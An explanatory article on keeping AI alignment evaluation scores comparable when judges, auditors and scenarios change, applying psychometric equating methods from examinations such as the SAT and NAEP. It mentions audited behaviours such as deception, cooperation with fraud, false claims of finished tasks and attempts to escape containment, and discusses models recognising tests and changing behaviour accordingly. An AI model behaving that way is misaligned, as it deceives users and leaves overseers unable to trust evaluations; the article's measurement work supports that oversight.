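# Keeping alignment evaluation scores comparable when judges and reference models change

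## Why can scores from two rounds of an alignment evaluation not simply be compared?

An alignment evaluation tests how an AI model behaves rather than how capable it is. It might check whether the model deceives the people it works for, helps with fraud when asked, or exceeds its permissions. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and publish the results in a system card, a long report that accompanies the release. Much of the behaviour they look for appears only in long conversations or extended work with software tools, and one evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts, so developers leave most of the reading and scoring to other language models.

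This gives a usable comparison of several models within one round. But the developer runs a new round with each release, sometimes only a few weeks after the last, and by then may have changed the test scenarios, the model that runs them or the model that scores them. If one model scored 1.6 in the spring and its successor scores 1.5 in the autumn, the successor may behave slightly better, the test may have changed, or both.

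### The automated behavioral audit

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs an evaluation of this kind. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes one edition, meaning one round with a fixed set of scenarios and a fixed set of models to run and score them. (Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards.) The evaluation starts from a largely handwritten set of about 2,100 scenario descriptions. Some are attempts at misuse, and some give the model a chance to misbehave on its own initiative, with high or low stakes. Others are routine work with a simulated user, or open-ended settings that might bring out surprising behavior.

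Each session involves three roles. The target is the model being tested. The auditor, which Anthropic calls the investigator, receives a scenario and plays the user and the environment. It writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), sends the user's messages, introduces tools and makes up their results. It can also write a turn as the target and see how the target continues, or rewind and try another approach, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. In the main runs, it can connect the target to real tools on isolated computers too. Afterwards, a separate model, the judge, reviews what the target did and scores it on several dozen dimensions, including overall misaligned behaviour, cooperation with fraud, sycophancy and false claims to have finished a task. Scores go up to 10, and lower is better on dimensions like these.

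Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions for each target, averaged the scores on each dimension and published the averages with 95% confidence intervals. Claude Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, was the judge and one of the two auditors. The other auditor was a "helpful-only" variant of Mythos 5, a version without safeguards. On overall misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, and better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

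### Rubric scores and win rates

The audit produces rubric scores, for which the judge reads one transcript and gives it a number on a described scale. The other common kind of score is a win rate, which also requires a reference model. The target and reference models answer the same prompts, and the judge picks the better answer in each pair (the more honest one, for example). The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the target's answer, counting each tie as half a win. With 110 wins, 20 ties and 70 losses on 200 prompts, the win rate is (110 + 10) / 200, or 60%.

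A win rate depends on both the target model and the reference model. If the developer switches to a stronger reference, the target's win rate might fall from 60% to 35% even though its answers are the same. A rubric score can't really be interpreted on its own either. In the September card, Anthropic warns that scores on some dimensions are hard to interpret in absolute terms and are "valuable primarily for comparing models".

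A model's average score on a dimension depends on how many scenarios give the behaviour a chance to appear. This is because, with few exceptions, the judge scores every transcript on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 2,000 scenarios are relevant to a dimension, and that a model scores 6 on those and 1 on the rest. Its average is (100 × 6 + 1,900 × 1) / 2,000 = 1.25. If the developer then replaces 100 of the irrelevant scenarios with relevant ones because the behaviour has become a concern, the model's average rises to 1.5 even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

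### What can change between editions

The target is the part that should change, since the point is to compare models, but a model's name does not fully identify a target. Anthropic also audited Fable 5.1 with its safety classifiers on. These can switch a conversation to an older model, and this fallback made the results slightly worse on several dimensions. For this comparison, Anthropic used a smaller set of about 720 conversation-only scenarios, in which the auditor simulates every tool result. The card therefore contains two sets of averages that share some labels, and readers should not subtract one set from the other.

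Scenarios change considerably between rounds. The summary page *Automated Behavioral Audit* lists 2,300 sessions, about 1,150 scenarios and roughly 30 dimensions for an April 2026 edition. By September the number of scenarios had nearly doubled, and some of the new ones test whether a model tries to break out of the closed environment in which it is working. Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later, and Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, puts its audit at roughly 2,000 scenarios. The total had hardly changed, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company had broadened its alignment testing to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. These additions are sensible, and keeping everything the same would be a mistake, because a test that never covered newly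 discovered failures would soon be of little use.

A change of auditor is harder to see from outside, because the scenario list can stay the same while the conversations change. A more capable auditor may find a weak spot that its predecessor missed, which raises the target's score although the target is no worse. A clumsy auditor may reveal that the situation is a test, and targets differ in how readily they notice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. A judge used readouts of the target's internal activity to rate whether the target treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The rating was 6 or more out of 10 in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema finds the wording around these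 figures confusing, and objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour. This awareness could be making the newer models' scores look better than they should, by an amount that nobody outside can work out.

The judge, meaning the scoring model together with its prompt and settings, can also change. A newer judge may catch a lie that the older one missed, or may be more lenient about a shortcut. The rubric, the written description of what each score is for, can change even when the judge does not. Anthropic defines overrefusal as refusing requests that are "not, on balance, likely to cause harm", and an edit to "on balance" could change every model's overrefusal score. New dimensions can also be added. The September edition introduced metrics for attempts to escape containment and for dangerous actions by a target that has concluded its situation is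 not real, and an older model has a score on them only if someone runs or scores it again. In a win-rate evaluation, the reference model can change too.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer audits model B and publishes a score of 1.6 for misaligned behaviour. Some months later it audits the successor, model C, with the same scenarios and auditor but a new judge, and C scores 1.5. Between the two system cards, the score has improved by 0.1, which most readers would call no change.

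The developer has kept B's transcripts, though, and gives them to the new judge, which scores them at 2.1.

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model B | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Model C | no score | 1.5 |

Both models now have a score from the same judge, and the improvement is 0.6. The published difference had two parts, the change in the model and the change in the judge:

C(new) − B(old) = [C(new) − B(new)] + [B(new) − B(old)]

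−0.1 = −0.6 + 0.5

The new judge is half a point harsher on B's material, and this hid most of the progress.

The error can also go in the other direction. Model D scores 1.6 under the old judge, and its successor, model E, scores 1.1 under a new one. The new judge also gives D's stored transcripts 1.1, so E behaves no better than D, and the apparent half-point improvement comes entirely from the new judge being more lenient. A reader with only the published scores would conclude that E was the large improvement and C the disappointment, when the reverse is true.

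Confidence intervals do not account for a change of judge. They describe how much the average would vary if the developer drew new sessions and scored them with the same judge. Suppose the scores of single sessions have a standard deviation of 2 points (an invented figure). With 4,100 sessions, the standard error of the average is 2 / √4,100, or about 0.03, so the 95% interval extends about 0.06 to either side. In practice it is somewhat wider, because an audit with about two sessions per scenario does not have 4,100 independent observations. A half-point shift between judges is about eight times the 0.06 margin. More sessions would narrow the interval but would not make the average comparable with last year's.

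Rescoring removes only the effect of changing the judge. If the developer had also replaced the auditor, B's stored transcripts would still contain the old auditor's conversations, and the 0.6 would combine C's better behaviour with any effect of the new auditor. To separate the two, the developer would have to run B again with the new auditor.

The 0.6 improvement is also measured on the new judge's scale, and the old judge might have produced a different figure. If the new judge adds half a point to everything, the old one would have given C a 1.0, and the improvement is 0.6 on both scales. But perhaps the new judge is harsher only about one behaviour, such as reporting unfinished work as finished, which B did often and C seldom does. The old judge might then have given C a 1.4, for an improvement of 0.2. Neither figure would be a mistake, since the two judges weigh that behaviour differently.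 If the old judge is still available, the developer can find out which case applies by running it on C's transcripts. It takes experiments to find out how much real judges differ and whether a formula can convert one judge's scores into the other's.

### What readers want from a series of scores

The least demanding use of the scores is to rank models tested in the same edition. This only requires that all the targets face the same scenarios, auditor, judge and rubric. A harsh judge doesn't change the order if it is equally harsh on every model. That may not hold in the September audit, where Mythos 5 was both the judge and one of the models compared. If it is more lenient towards text like its own, even the order is in doubt. However, the September order is consistent with the previous edition. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 surpassed Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on a variety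 of the audit's measures, and in September Opus 5 again did better than Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. This agreement is decent evidence for the order, and it doesn't require subtracting a July score from a September one.

Many readers want to know how much better this year's model is than last year's. The size of the difference matters here, so the two scores have to be on the same scale. Anthropic reported the broader testing and, in the same text, announced that Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores of any model to date. To learn how far Opus 5.5 had moved from Mythos 5.1, a reader would need something that connects the two editions, such as rescored old transcripts or an old model's results on the new test. School examiners have the same problem when pupils sit different papers. Their strictest remedy, equating, aims to make scores from the two papers interchangeable.

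Scores most need to be comparable when they are judged against a fixed threshold. A developer may commit to extra safeguards if a score crosses a threshold, which then has to mean the same thing for as long as the commitment stands. One example of the difficulty is a separate test in the same system cards, which measures how well a model can run a simulated covert influence campaign. In July, using what it called an updated version of the test, Anthropic placed a helpful-only version of Opus 5 well below the capability needed to run such an operation autonomously. In September, the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation, but the company classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 then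 put that model's helpful-only variant above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1. This ranks the three models but doesn't show which side of the threshold Opus 5.5 is on, because the Mythos 5.1 result was itself inconclusive. Sometimes outsiders don't know where the threshold is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this complaint about the biological-risk results in the November card, where he wants to know what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold.

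A uniform shift in the judge doesn't change the order of models within an edition, and it doesn't affect a comparison over time once both models have scores from the same judge. But it always changes how far a model is from a fixed threshold. Suppose the developer of model B had promised extra safeguards for any model scoring above 2.0. B scored 1.6 under the old judge but scores 2.1 under the new one, on the same transcripts, so it now exceeds the threshold. If the new judge adds half a point to every score, the developer can raise the threshold to 2.5 and keep its promise. If the new judge is harsher only about some behaviours, the right correction depends on what each model does, and there may be no single number on the new scale that is equivalent to the old 2.0.

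## How do testing programmes keep scores comparable across forms and years?

The 2.0 threshold in the last example works like a pass mark, which examination boards have to keep at the same standard every year. They can't reuse last year's paper, because candidates would have seen it, so they write a new version, or form, to the same specification. Two forms are rarely equally hard. If the pass mark stays at 60 and this year's form is three marks harder, a candidate who would have scored 60 last year gets 57 and fails. Equating finds the score on the new form that corresponds to the old 60, which in this case is 57.

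Comparing the difficulty of two forms would be simple if the same candidates sat both. Usually a different year group sits each one, so a higher average may mean that the form was easier or that the candidates were better.

Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, traces the practice of keeping scores comparable across forms to the Army Alpha, an intelligence test that the US Army used to select recruits in the First World War. Its makers wrote several forms to prevent cheating and assigned the questions to them at random. They then checked how hard each form was, dropped the ones that differed too much, and treated raw scores on the rest as interchangeable. Modern programmes also build their forms to match, but they correct scores for any remaining difference.

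### What equating requires

After a successful equating, a converted score from form X can stand in for a score on form Y for any purpose. The usual list of requirements, which the psychometricians Neil Dorans and Paul Holland set out in 2000, has five entries:

- Same construct: both forms measure the same knowledge or skill. No formula can equate a mathematics test with a reading test, however closely the scores correlate.
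- Equal reliability: chance plays the same part in both sets of scores. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between test takers.
- Symmetry: if 62 on X converts to 61 on Y, then 61 on Y converts back to 62 on X.
- Equity: no test taker, strong or weak, has a reason to prefer one form to the other.
- Population invariance: the conversion comes out the same whichever group supplies the data, for example men or women.

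Moses adds equal conditions of measurement, meaning the same instructions, layout, timing and scoring procedures. A board cannot control some conditions, such as how much depends on the result and how people prepare for the test.

### Concordance and prediction

Programmes can apply much the same arithmetic to tests that differ in content, but the result means less. A concordance is a table that pairs scores on two different tests by their rank in some group of test-takers. When the College Board redesigned the SAT, its college admissions test, in 2016, it planned concordances so that colleges could compare applicants who had taken the old test with those who had taken the new one.

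A concordance holds for the group whose scores were used to build it and may fail for others. For example, the SAT programme set the scale for its mathematics section in June 1940 by linking it to the verbal section (Dorans, 2002, *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions*). Later work by Dorans and Holland showed that links between these two sections differ for men and women.

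Prediction instead aims to make the best guess at someone's score on one test from their score on another. Suppose two tests both have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and their scores correlate at 0.8. The best prediction for someone with 70 on the first is 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 66 on the second. But the best prediction for someone with 66 on the second is 50 + 0.8 × 16 = 62.8 on the first, not 70. Predicted scores are closer to the average in both directions, so prediction fails the symmetry requirement. A board that converted scores this way would penalise strong candidates for having sat the other form.

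### Three ways to collect the data

In a single-group design, the same people take both forms. Their ability is the same on both, so any difference in their scores comes from the forms, chance, tiredness or practice. Programmes can measure the effects of tiredness and practice by having half the group take the forms in the opposite order. This design needs the fewest people, but few candidates will sit a long examination twice.

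An equivalent-groups design assigns the forms at random, often by handing out X and Y alternately along the rows. With enough candidates, the two groups are equally able on average. The ACT, another US admissions test, uses this design, as has the SAT since its 2016 redesign. The design needs larger samples, and exposing both forms at once is a security risk.

When different populations take the two forms, for example because each year group sits its own paper, programmes use a nonequivalent-groups design with an anchor test. Both groups answer a common set of questions, the anchor, and the difference in their anchor scores shows how much they differ in ability. The anchor can count towards the score or sit in a separate section. A separate section must be hard to recognise, because people who know that it doesn't count may not try. The standard advice in Moses is to make the anchor representative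 of the whole test, with at least 20 questions or 20% of the test's length, and to put an anchor that counts towards the score in a similar position on both forms. Alignment evaluations could use scenarios, models or stored transcripts as anchors.

### Linear and equipercentile equating

Linear equating matches scores that lie the same number of standard deviations from the mean. With μ for a mean and σ for a standard deviation, a score x on form X becomes

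l(x) = μ_Y + (σ_Y / σ_X)(x − μ_X)

on form Y. Both sets of figures must describe the same group or equivalent groups.

Equipercentile equating matches scores with the same percentile rank. If F(x) is the share of test takers who score x or less on form X, and G is the corresponding function for form Y, the conversion is

e(x) = G⁻¹[F(x)].

Equipercentile equating matches scores that have the same percentile rank, so if 70% of the group score 62 or less on form X and 70% score 60 or less on form Y, a 62 on X converts to a 60 on Y. When the two score distributions have the same shape, linear equating gives the same result. If one form is harder only for weak candidates, the equipercentile curve can reflect that difference, unlike a straight line. However, the curve also picks up chance irregularities in the data, so testers usually smooth the distributions, which adds a little bias but reduces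 random error.

### A chained example

Neither formula works directly when the two groups differ in ability. Chained equating gets round this by converting X to the anchor in one group and the anchor to Y in the other. Suppose the groups have these results:

| | Own form | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Group P | Form X: mean 62, SD 10 | mean 12, SD 3 |
| Group Q | Form Y: mean 65, SD 12 | mean 13, SD 3 |

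For a score of 62 on form X, the two steps are

X to anchor, in group P: 12 + (3/10)(62 − 62) = 12

anchor to Y, in group Q: 65 + (12/3)(12 − 13) = 61

A score of 62 on form X corresponds to 61 on form Y, so Y is slightly harder at that point, even though group Q, which took Y, averaged three marks more than the group that took X. Group Q was abler. It scored one mark higher on the anchor, which is a third of a standard deviation and equivalent to four marks on form Y. If the forms were equally hard, we would therefore expect group Q to lead by about four marks rather than three.

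The same two steps turn any score x on X into 61 + 1.2(x − 62) on Y. The forms are equally hard at 67, and above that Y is easier, so a 72 on X becomes a 73 on Y. If both forms are out of 100, a perfect score on X becomes 106.6, which is above the maximum on Y. Linear equating often produces out-of-range scores like this at the ends of the scale.

The converted score also depends on the equating method. Tucker equating, another linear method, uses the anchor to predict how each group would have done on the form it didn't take. Suppose scores on each form correlate with the anchor at 0.8. Each extra anchor mark then predicts 0.8 × 10/3 = 2.67 more marks on X and 0.8 × 12/3 = 3.2 more on Y. A combined group, half P and half Q, would average 12.5 on the anchor, 63.3 on X and 63.4 on Y, so the linear formula converts a 62 on X to 61.8 instead of 61. Moses reports that the two approaches agree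 when the groups do equally well on the anchor or when the anchor correlates perfectly with both forms. Chaining tends to be less biased when the groups differ a lot, while predicting from the anchor has the smaller error when they differ little.

The data can't show which of the two answers is right. Von Davier and Liu (2006) point out in *Population Invariance of Test Equating and Linking* that nobody in group P took form Y and nobody in group Q took form X, so every method has to make an untestable assumption. Chaining assumes that both links in the chain hold for the other group too, and Tucker equating assumes the same of the regression lines and the scatter around them.

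Population invariance offers a partial check. An analyst computes the conversion separately for subgroups, such as men and women, and measures how far the results spread around the overall one:

RMSD(x) = √( Σ wⱼ [eⱼ(x) − e(x)]² ) / σ_Y

Here eⱼ is the conversion for subgroup j and wⱼ is its weight. If a score of 62 converts to 61 overall, 61.5 for men and 60.5 for women, and the two groups have equal weights, the result is 0.5 / 12, or about 0.04 standard deviations. A large value suggests that the forms measure partly different things.

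### Linking with item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) models the answer to each question instead of the total score. In a common version, a person with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)]).

The difficulty b is the ability at which the chance of success is one half, and the discrimination a describes how steeply that chance rises with ability. Ability has no natural zero or unit, so software usually sets the mean of the group it is analysing to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. Two groups analysed separately therefore end up on different scales, each with a mean of 0 even if one group is much abler.

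The anchor questions connect them. If the model fits, their difficulties on the two scales differ only by a stretch A and a shift B, apart from estimation error:

θ₁ = Aθ₂ + B, b₁ = Ab₂ + B, a₁ = a₂ / A

The mean-sigma method gets both constants from the estimated difficulties of the anchor questions:

A = σ(b₁) / σ(b₂), B = mean(b₁) − A × mean(b₂)

Briggs's *IRT Equating using mirt* tests equating on simulated data with known true values. Two groups of 500 students take different 20-question forms that share ten questions. On the first group's scale, the second group has a true mean of 0.5 and a true standard deviation of 0.8. The mean-sigma method estimates these as 0.45 and 0.51. The estimated mean is close, but the standard deviation is too low, so a student one standard deviation above the second group's mean is placed at 0.96 instead of 1.3.

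The error comes from a few easy questions. The second group got most of them right, so their answers gave little information about exactly how easy the questions were. One had an estimated difficulty of −3.34 on the second form, against −0.92 on the first. Such values inflate σ(b₂) and push A down. The Stocking-Lord method instead chooses A and B so that the expected anchor score at each ability is as similar as possible on the two scales. It gives 0.49 and 0.67, which is better but still too narrow.

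### How accurate are the methods?

*The biggest equating study in the world… ever* (Benton and Carroll, 2025) compared 69 equating methods on real data from 1,000 Cambridge examinations, each with at least 5,000 candidates. The researchers split each examination into two shorter forms that shared some questions. Every candidate had answered all the questions, so an equipercentile conversion between the forms, based on all the candidates, could serve as the true answer. The researchers then drew two samples of candidates, kept only one sample's answers to the first form and the other's answers to the second, and used each method to estimate the conversion.

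They did this in 60 scenarios, combining five sample sizes, four anchor lengths and three degrees of difference between the groups. To create the largest difference, they split candidates by whether they had gained a mark on one chosen question, which put the groups about 0.8 standard deviations apart on average. For the medium difference they reassigned half the candidates at random, and for equivalent groups they reassigned all of them at random.

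The table gives the best method when anchor items made up a quarter of each form. The percentages are the average error in the converted score, as a share of the maximum mark.

| Candidates per form | Equivalent groups | Medium difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Odds-transform, 2.1% | Odds-transform, 2.6% | Partial credit, 2.9% |
| 100 | Odds-transform, 1.7% | Partial credit, 2.1% | Partial credit, 2.5% |
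| 500 | Frequency estimation, 0.9% | Generalised partial credit, 1.2% | Generalised partial credit, 1.7% |
| 1,000 | Frequency estimation, 0.6% | Generalised partial credit, 0.9% | Generalised partial credit, 1.5% |
| 2,000 | Frequency estimation, 0.4% | Generalised partial credit, 0.8% | Generalised partial credit, 1.4% |

Odds-transform equating, which Benton and Carroll developed for the study, uses a smooth curve to match zero, the mean and the maximum on one form to the same points on the other. The partial credit model is a simple IRT model that assumes all questions discriminate equally well, and the generalised version lets them differ. Frequency estimation reweights the groups to have the same distribution of anchor scores, then applies equipercentile equating. The study used a smoothed version.

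The simple methods do best with little data, and the flexible ones overtake them as the data increase. The choice of method often matters less than the table suggests, because the best three methods in a scenario were usually within about 0.1 percentage points of one another. The data matter more than the method. With 2,000 candidates per form and the largest group difference, frequency estimation without smoothing had a median error of 6.5% when the anchor made up 18% of the form and 3.3% when it made up 40%. The length of the anchor hardly mattered when the groups were equivalent.

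These percentages measure linking error, the uncertainty that the conversion itself adds to a comparison. On a typical form of 38 marks, 1.4% is about half a mark and 2.9% is about one mark. The study also tested not equating at all, which treats equal percentage scores on the two forms as equivalent. With 2,000 candidates this was much worse than the other methods, but with 50 it was broadly comparable to many of them. A conversion based on very few candidates can introduce nearly as much error as it removes.

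The errors are also close to a best case, because both forms came from one examination that candidates had sat in one go. The anchor questions therefore appeared in the same context and were marked the same way for everyone. A board linking this year's paper to last year's can't count on either condition.

### Lord's objection

In 1980 Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service, argued that strict equating is either impossible or unnecessary. Strict equating requires equity, meaning that it makes no difference to candidates which form they sit. Lord took this to mean that a candidate of any ability must have the same chance of getting each converted score on either form.

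Suppose two tests have a pass mark of 60 and both give the right score on average, but chance errors have a standard deviation of 5 on one and 10 on the other. A candidate whose true level is 55 passes the more precise test 16% of the time and the noisier one 31% of the time. For a candidate at 65, the figures are 84% and 69%. The weaker candidate would therefore do better with the noisy test, and the stronger candidate with the precise one. Rescaling the noisy test doesn't remove this difference. Halving every score's distance from 60 reduces the standard deviation of the errors to 5, but it also moves the candidates' true levels to 57.5 and 62.5, so their chances of passing don't change.

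Equal overall reliability isn't enough for strict equity, because the size of the errors at each level of ability depends on the questions. A form with many hard questions measures strong candidates more precisely than weak ones. Lord concluded that strict equity is possible only if both tests are perfectly reliable, which no real test is, or if they are identical in every statistical respect, in which case scores don't need converting.

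Testers generally accept the argument and use less strict requirements. Moses describes the full requirements as aspirational and discusses two weaker forms of equity. First-order equity requires only that a candidate's expected score be the same on both forms, and second-order equity requires that the spread of the candidate's scores be the same too. The two tests in the example meet the first condition but not the second. Linear equating can meet both if the forms measure the same thing and are equally reliable. One chapter of *Mixed-Format Tests* (Kolen and Lee, 2011) compares equating methods by how closely they achieve equity, and so treats equity as a matter of degree.

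This reply seems good enough for examination boards. They keep the length, content and marking of their forms the same, so the remaining unfairness is small, and with large samples, leaving the scores unconverted would be worse. But the reply depends on that consistency. If one test is much noisier than the other, Lord's objection applies in full, and it matters most to candidates near the threshold.

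### The SAT changes its scale on purpose

A programme can equate every form well and still report misleading scores. From 1926 to 1939, the SAT scaled each year's scores to a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, so scores from different years were not comparable. This caused little trouble while the programme held one sitting a year. In 1938 it held two, and it became clear that candidates were at a disadvantage if they took the test with an abler group. From the early 1940s, the programme therefore linked each new form to scales set in 1941 and 1942. Dorans recounts that those scales were based on slightly more than 10,000 people who took the test in 1941.

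The link lasted for half a century, but the people taking the test changed. In 1941, most were applying to Ivy League and other prestigious eastern colleges. A 1961 report led by the statistician S. S. Wilks acknowledged that the 1941 group no longer represented current test takers, but advised the College Board to keep the scale unchanged and explain it better. By 1990 the mean was 422 on the verbal section and 475 on mathematics.

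Officials told Education Week (1994) that many students, parents and teachers misread these numbers, taking any score below 500 to be below average and a 450 in mathematics to be as good as a 450 in the verbal section. Another problem was that new verbal forms often had no raw score that converted to 800. Policy still gave 800 to anyone with a perfect paper, so leaving one of the 85 questions blank could lower a student's score by 30 or 40 points.

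In April 1995 the College Board replaced the SAT's verbal and math scales. It set the mean to 500 and the standard deviation to 110 on each section for a group of 1,052,000 students who were due to graduate in 1990, using their scores from 35 editions of the test. The average verbal score in that group rose by 78 points solely because of the new scale.

The change did not harm comparisons over time, because the College Board had a conversion from every old score to a new one. Anyone who compared the 1994 and 1996 averages without converting would have seen a large apparent gain caused by the new scale. Dorans treats a score scale as infrastructure that needs occasional repair, which seems right if the programme announces the repair and provides the conversion.

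### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils to follow national trends. Its 1986 reading results showed large drops since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that officials were investigating the drops and had delayed publication by at least four months.

NAEP's own staff looked for an error and ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*). Oddly, 13-year-olds had improved slightly. Changes in how NAEP had run the assessment remained a possible cause, but the staff couldn't measure the size of their effect from the existing data.

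Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* that an outside panel also blamed the declines on the changes in design and administration. One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, argued that the declines were real. According to Rothman, the panel also found that the gap between strong and weak readers was much wider in 1986 than in 1984, which the averages had hidden. The majority thought the changes might have particularly hurt weaker pupils. If so, adding a fixed number of points to every 1986 score would have been the wrong correction.

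Progress required new data, which NAEP collected in 1988 by giving pupils both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) reported that reading had declined slightly between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages and was back at its 1984 level by 1988 (summarised in Rothman, 1990, *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*). The steep fall in the 1986 results probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. The report still described the 1986 results as not fully understood, and NAEP again left them out of its trend.

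Zwick (1992) attributes part of the apparent drop in NAEP scores to changes in the order and context of the questions. Questions common to both years should have linked the two scales, but IRT linking assumes that a question is equally hard wherever it appears. If pupils find the common questions harder because of what surrounds them, their estimated ability falls even if their actual ability has not changed. NCES's *Assumptions of the Item Scaling Models*, part of NAEP's technical documentation, now covers context effects alongside the other assumptions.

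The 1990 report gave a rule that testers still quote: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also recommended using new questions for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

### From examinations to alignment evaluations

An alignment evaluation has rough counterparts for most of these parts, and sometimes the developer is better off than an examination board. A target starts each session fresh, so it can take two editions without getting tired or remembering the first. This makes the single-group design, which boards can seldom use, fairly easy for a developer that still has its old models. When only the judge changes, thousands of stored transcripts can take the place of the examinees and be rescored, much as boards rescore old papers to check their raters.

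Two parts of an alignment evaluation don't fit the comparison with testing programmes well. The auditor resembles the examiner in an oral examination more than anything in a written one. The reference model in a win-rate evaluation is closest to the comparison group used for the SAT before 1941, which changed every year and against which scores were interpreted.

| Educational testing | Alignment evaluation | Where the match is poor |
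|---|---|---|
| Examinee | Target | An edition compares a handful of targets, while even the smallest samples in the Cambridge study had 50 candidates per form. Successive models are not a sample from any stable population, so population invariance is hard to check. |
| Item | Scenario | Every examinee reads the same question, but the auditor turns one scenario into a different conversation each time. |
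| Form | Edition | Boards write each form to the same specification. Developers broaden their editions on purpose, and may replace the auditor or the judge at the same time. |
| Rater | Judge | A board has many raters, and their individual habits partly cancel out. A single judge may score every transcript, so its habits affect all the scores, and replacing it changes all of them at once. |

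## What can serve as an anchor between two editions, and when does it fail?

An examination board linking this year's paper to last year's mostly relies on common questions, because it can't call back last year's candidates. A developer can carry old scenarios into the new edition, but it can also run old models through the new edition or give old transcripts to the new judge. Each kind of anchor holds different parts of the evaluation constant, so each corrects for different changes.

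| Anchor | How it connects the editions | Changes it corrects for | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Targets in both editions face a common set of scenarios | Changes in the rest of the scenario set | The common scenarios, the auditor and the judge |
| Models | An old model goes through the whole new edition | Any mixture of new scenarios, new auditor and new judge | The old model, with its settings and safeguards |
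| Stored transcripts | The new judge scores sessions that the old judge scored | A new judge, prompt or rubric | The text of the transcripts |

Stored transcripts have the narrowest use as an anchor, because rescoring them measures only the effect of changing the judge. Rerunning an old model measures the combined effect of every change between editions, without separating them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that model F scored 2.0 for misaligned behaviour in the spring edition. For the autumn edition, the developer replaces the judge and a third of the scenarios. F now scores 2.6, and the new model G scores 2.3. G is better than F by 0.3 on the autumn scale, and that comparison needs no conversion. Estimating G's spring score is harder. If the autumn edition adds 0.6 to every model's score, G would have scored 1.7 in the spring. But suppose another old model, H, went from 4.0 to 5.8.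 The line through F and H has a slope of 1.6 and puts G's spring score at about 1.8. The developer couldn't have learned from F alone that the shift grows with the score, and two models are still too few to check whether the relationship between the scales is linear.

Scenarios used in both editions can link the scores of models that were never tested in the same edition, which helps when the old models are no longer available. This only works if the auditor and judge stay the same, because a scenario's difficulty depends on both.

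Translated benchmarks show how easily an item's difficulty can change. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares the difficulty of the same questions in different languages. It finds that roughly a third to a half of them shifted, even after adjusting for each language's overall difficulty. A new auditor, unlike a translator, does not try to keep each item the same, so a developer that replaces its auditor should probably treat its old scenarios as new ones.

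### Fitting new scenarios to an old scale

Item response theory makes scenario anchors more useful, because it can put models that faced different scenarios on one scale. With safe behaviour in place of a correct answer, the usual two-parameter formula becomes

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

Here θ is the target's level of safe behaviour, and b and a are now the scenario's difficulty and discrimination. The formula requires a pass or fail result, so a developer with rubric scores would have to choose a cut-off or use a version that allows partial credit.

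Fixed-parameter calibration adds new scenarios without moving the scale:

1. The developer fits the formula to the first edition. This gives an a and a b for every scenario and a θ for every model.
2. It chooses some scenarios as anchors and freezes their a and b.
3. In the next edition, a group of calibration models faces both the anchors and the new scenarios. Their behaviour on the anchors, combined with the frozen values, places them on the old scale.
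4. The developer finds the a and b for each new scenario that best fit these models' behaviour.

For example, suppose calibration models at θ = 0 behave safely in 27% of sessions on a new scenario, those at θ = 1 in 50% and those at θ = 2 in 73%. The log-odds are −1, 0 and 1, so the scenario has a = 1 and b = 1. If a later target is tested only on scenarios like this one and behaves safely in 73% of sessions, it gets a θ of 2 on the old scale, even though it was never tested on an old scenario.

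In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) tested the method on two collections of capability benchmarks. One had 395 models and six datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. The other had 428 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. The researchers added the datasets one at a time in random order and kept a few questions from each as anchors. They used each test model's answers to the anchors to predict its accuracy on the newly added dataset.

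With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error did not build up with each added dataset. The main alternative, refitting every question and model at each step, was no more accurate and took more computation with every addition. It also changes the scale each time, so θ values from earlier rounds are no longer comparable with new ones.

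The gain over averaging a random sample of questions was largest when there were few anchors. On the leaderboard data, 25 anchors per dataset gave a rank correlation of 0.88 with the full results, against 0.82 for random questions. With 200, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.96. On MMLU, random questions already did as well as anchors at 25.

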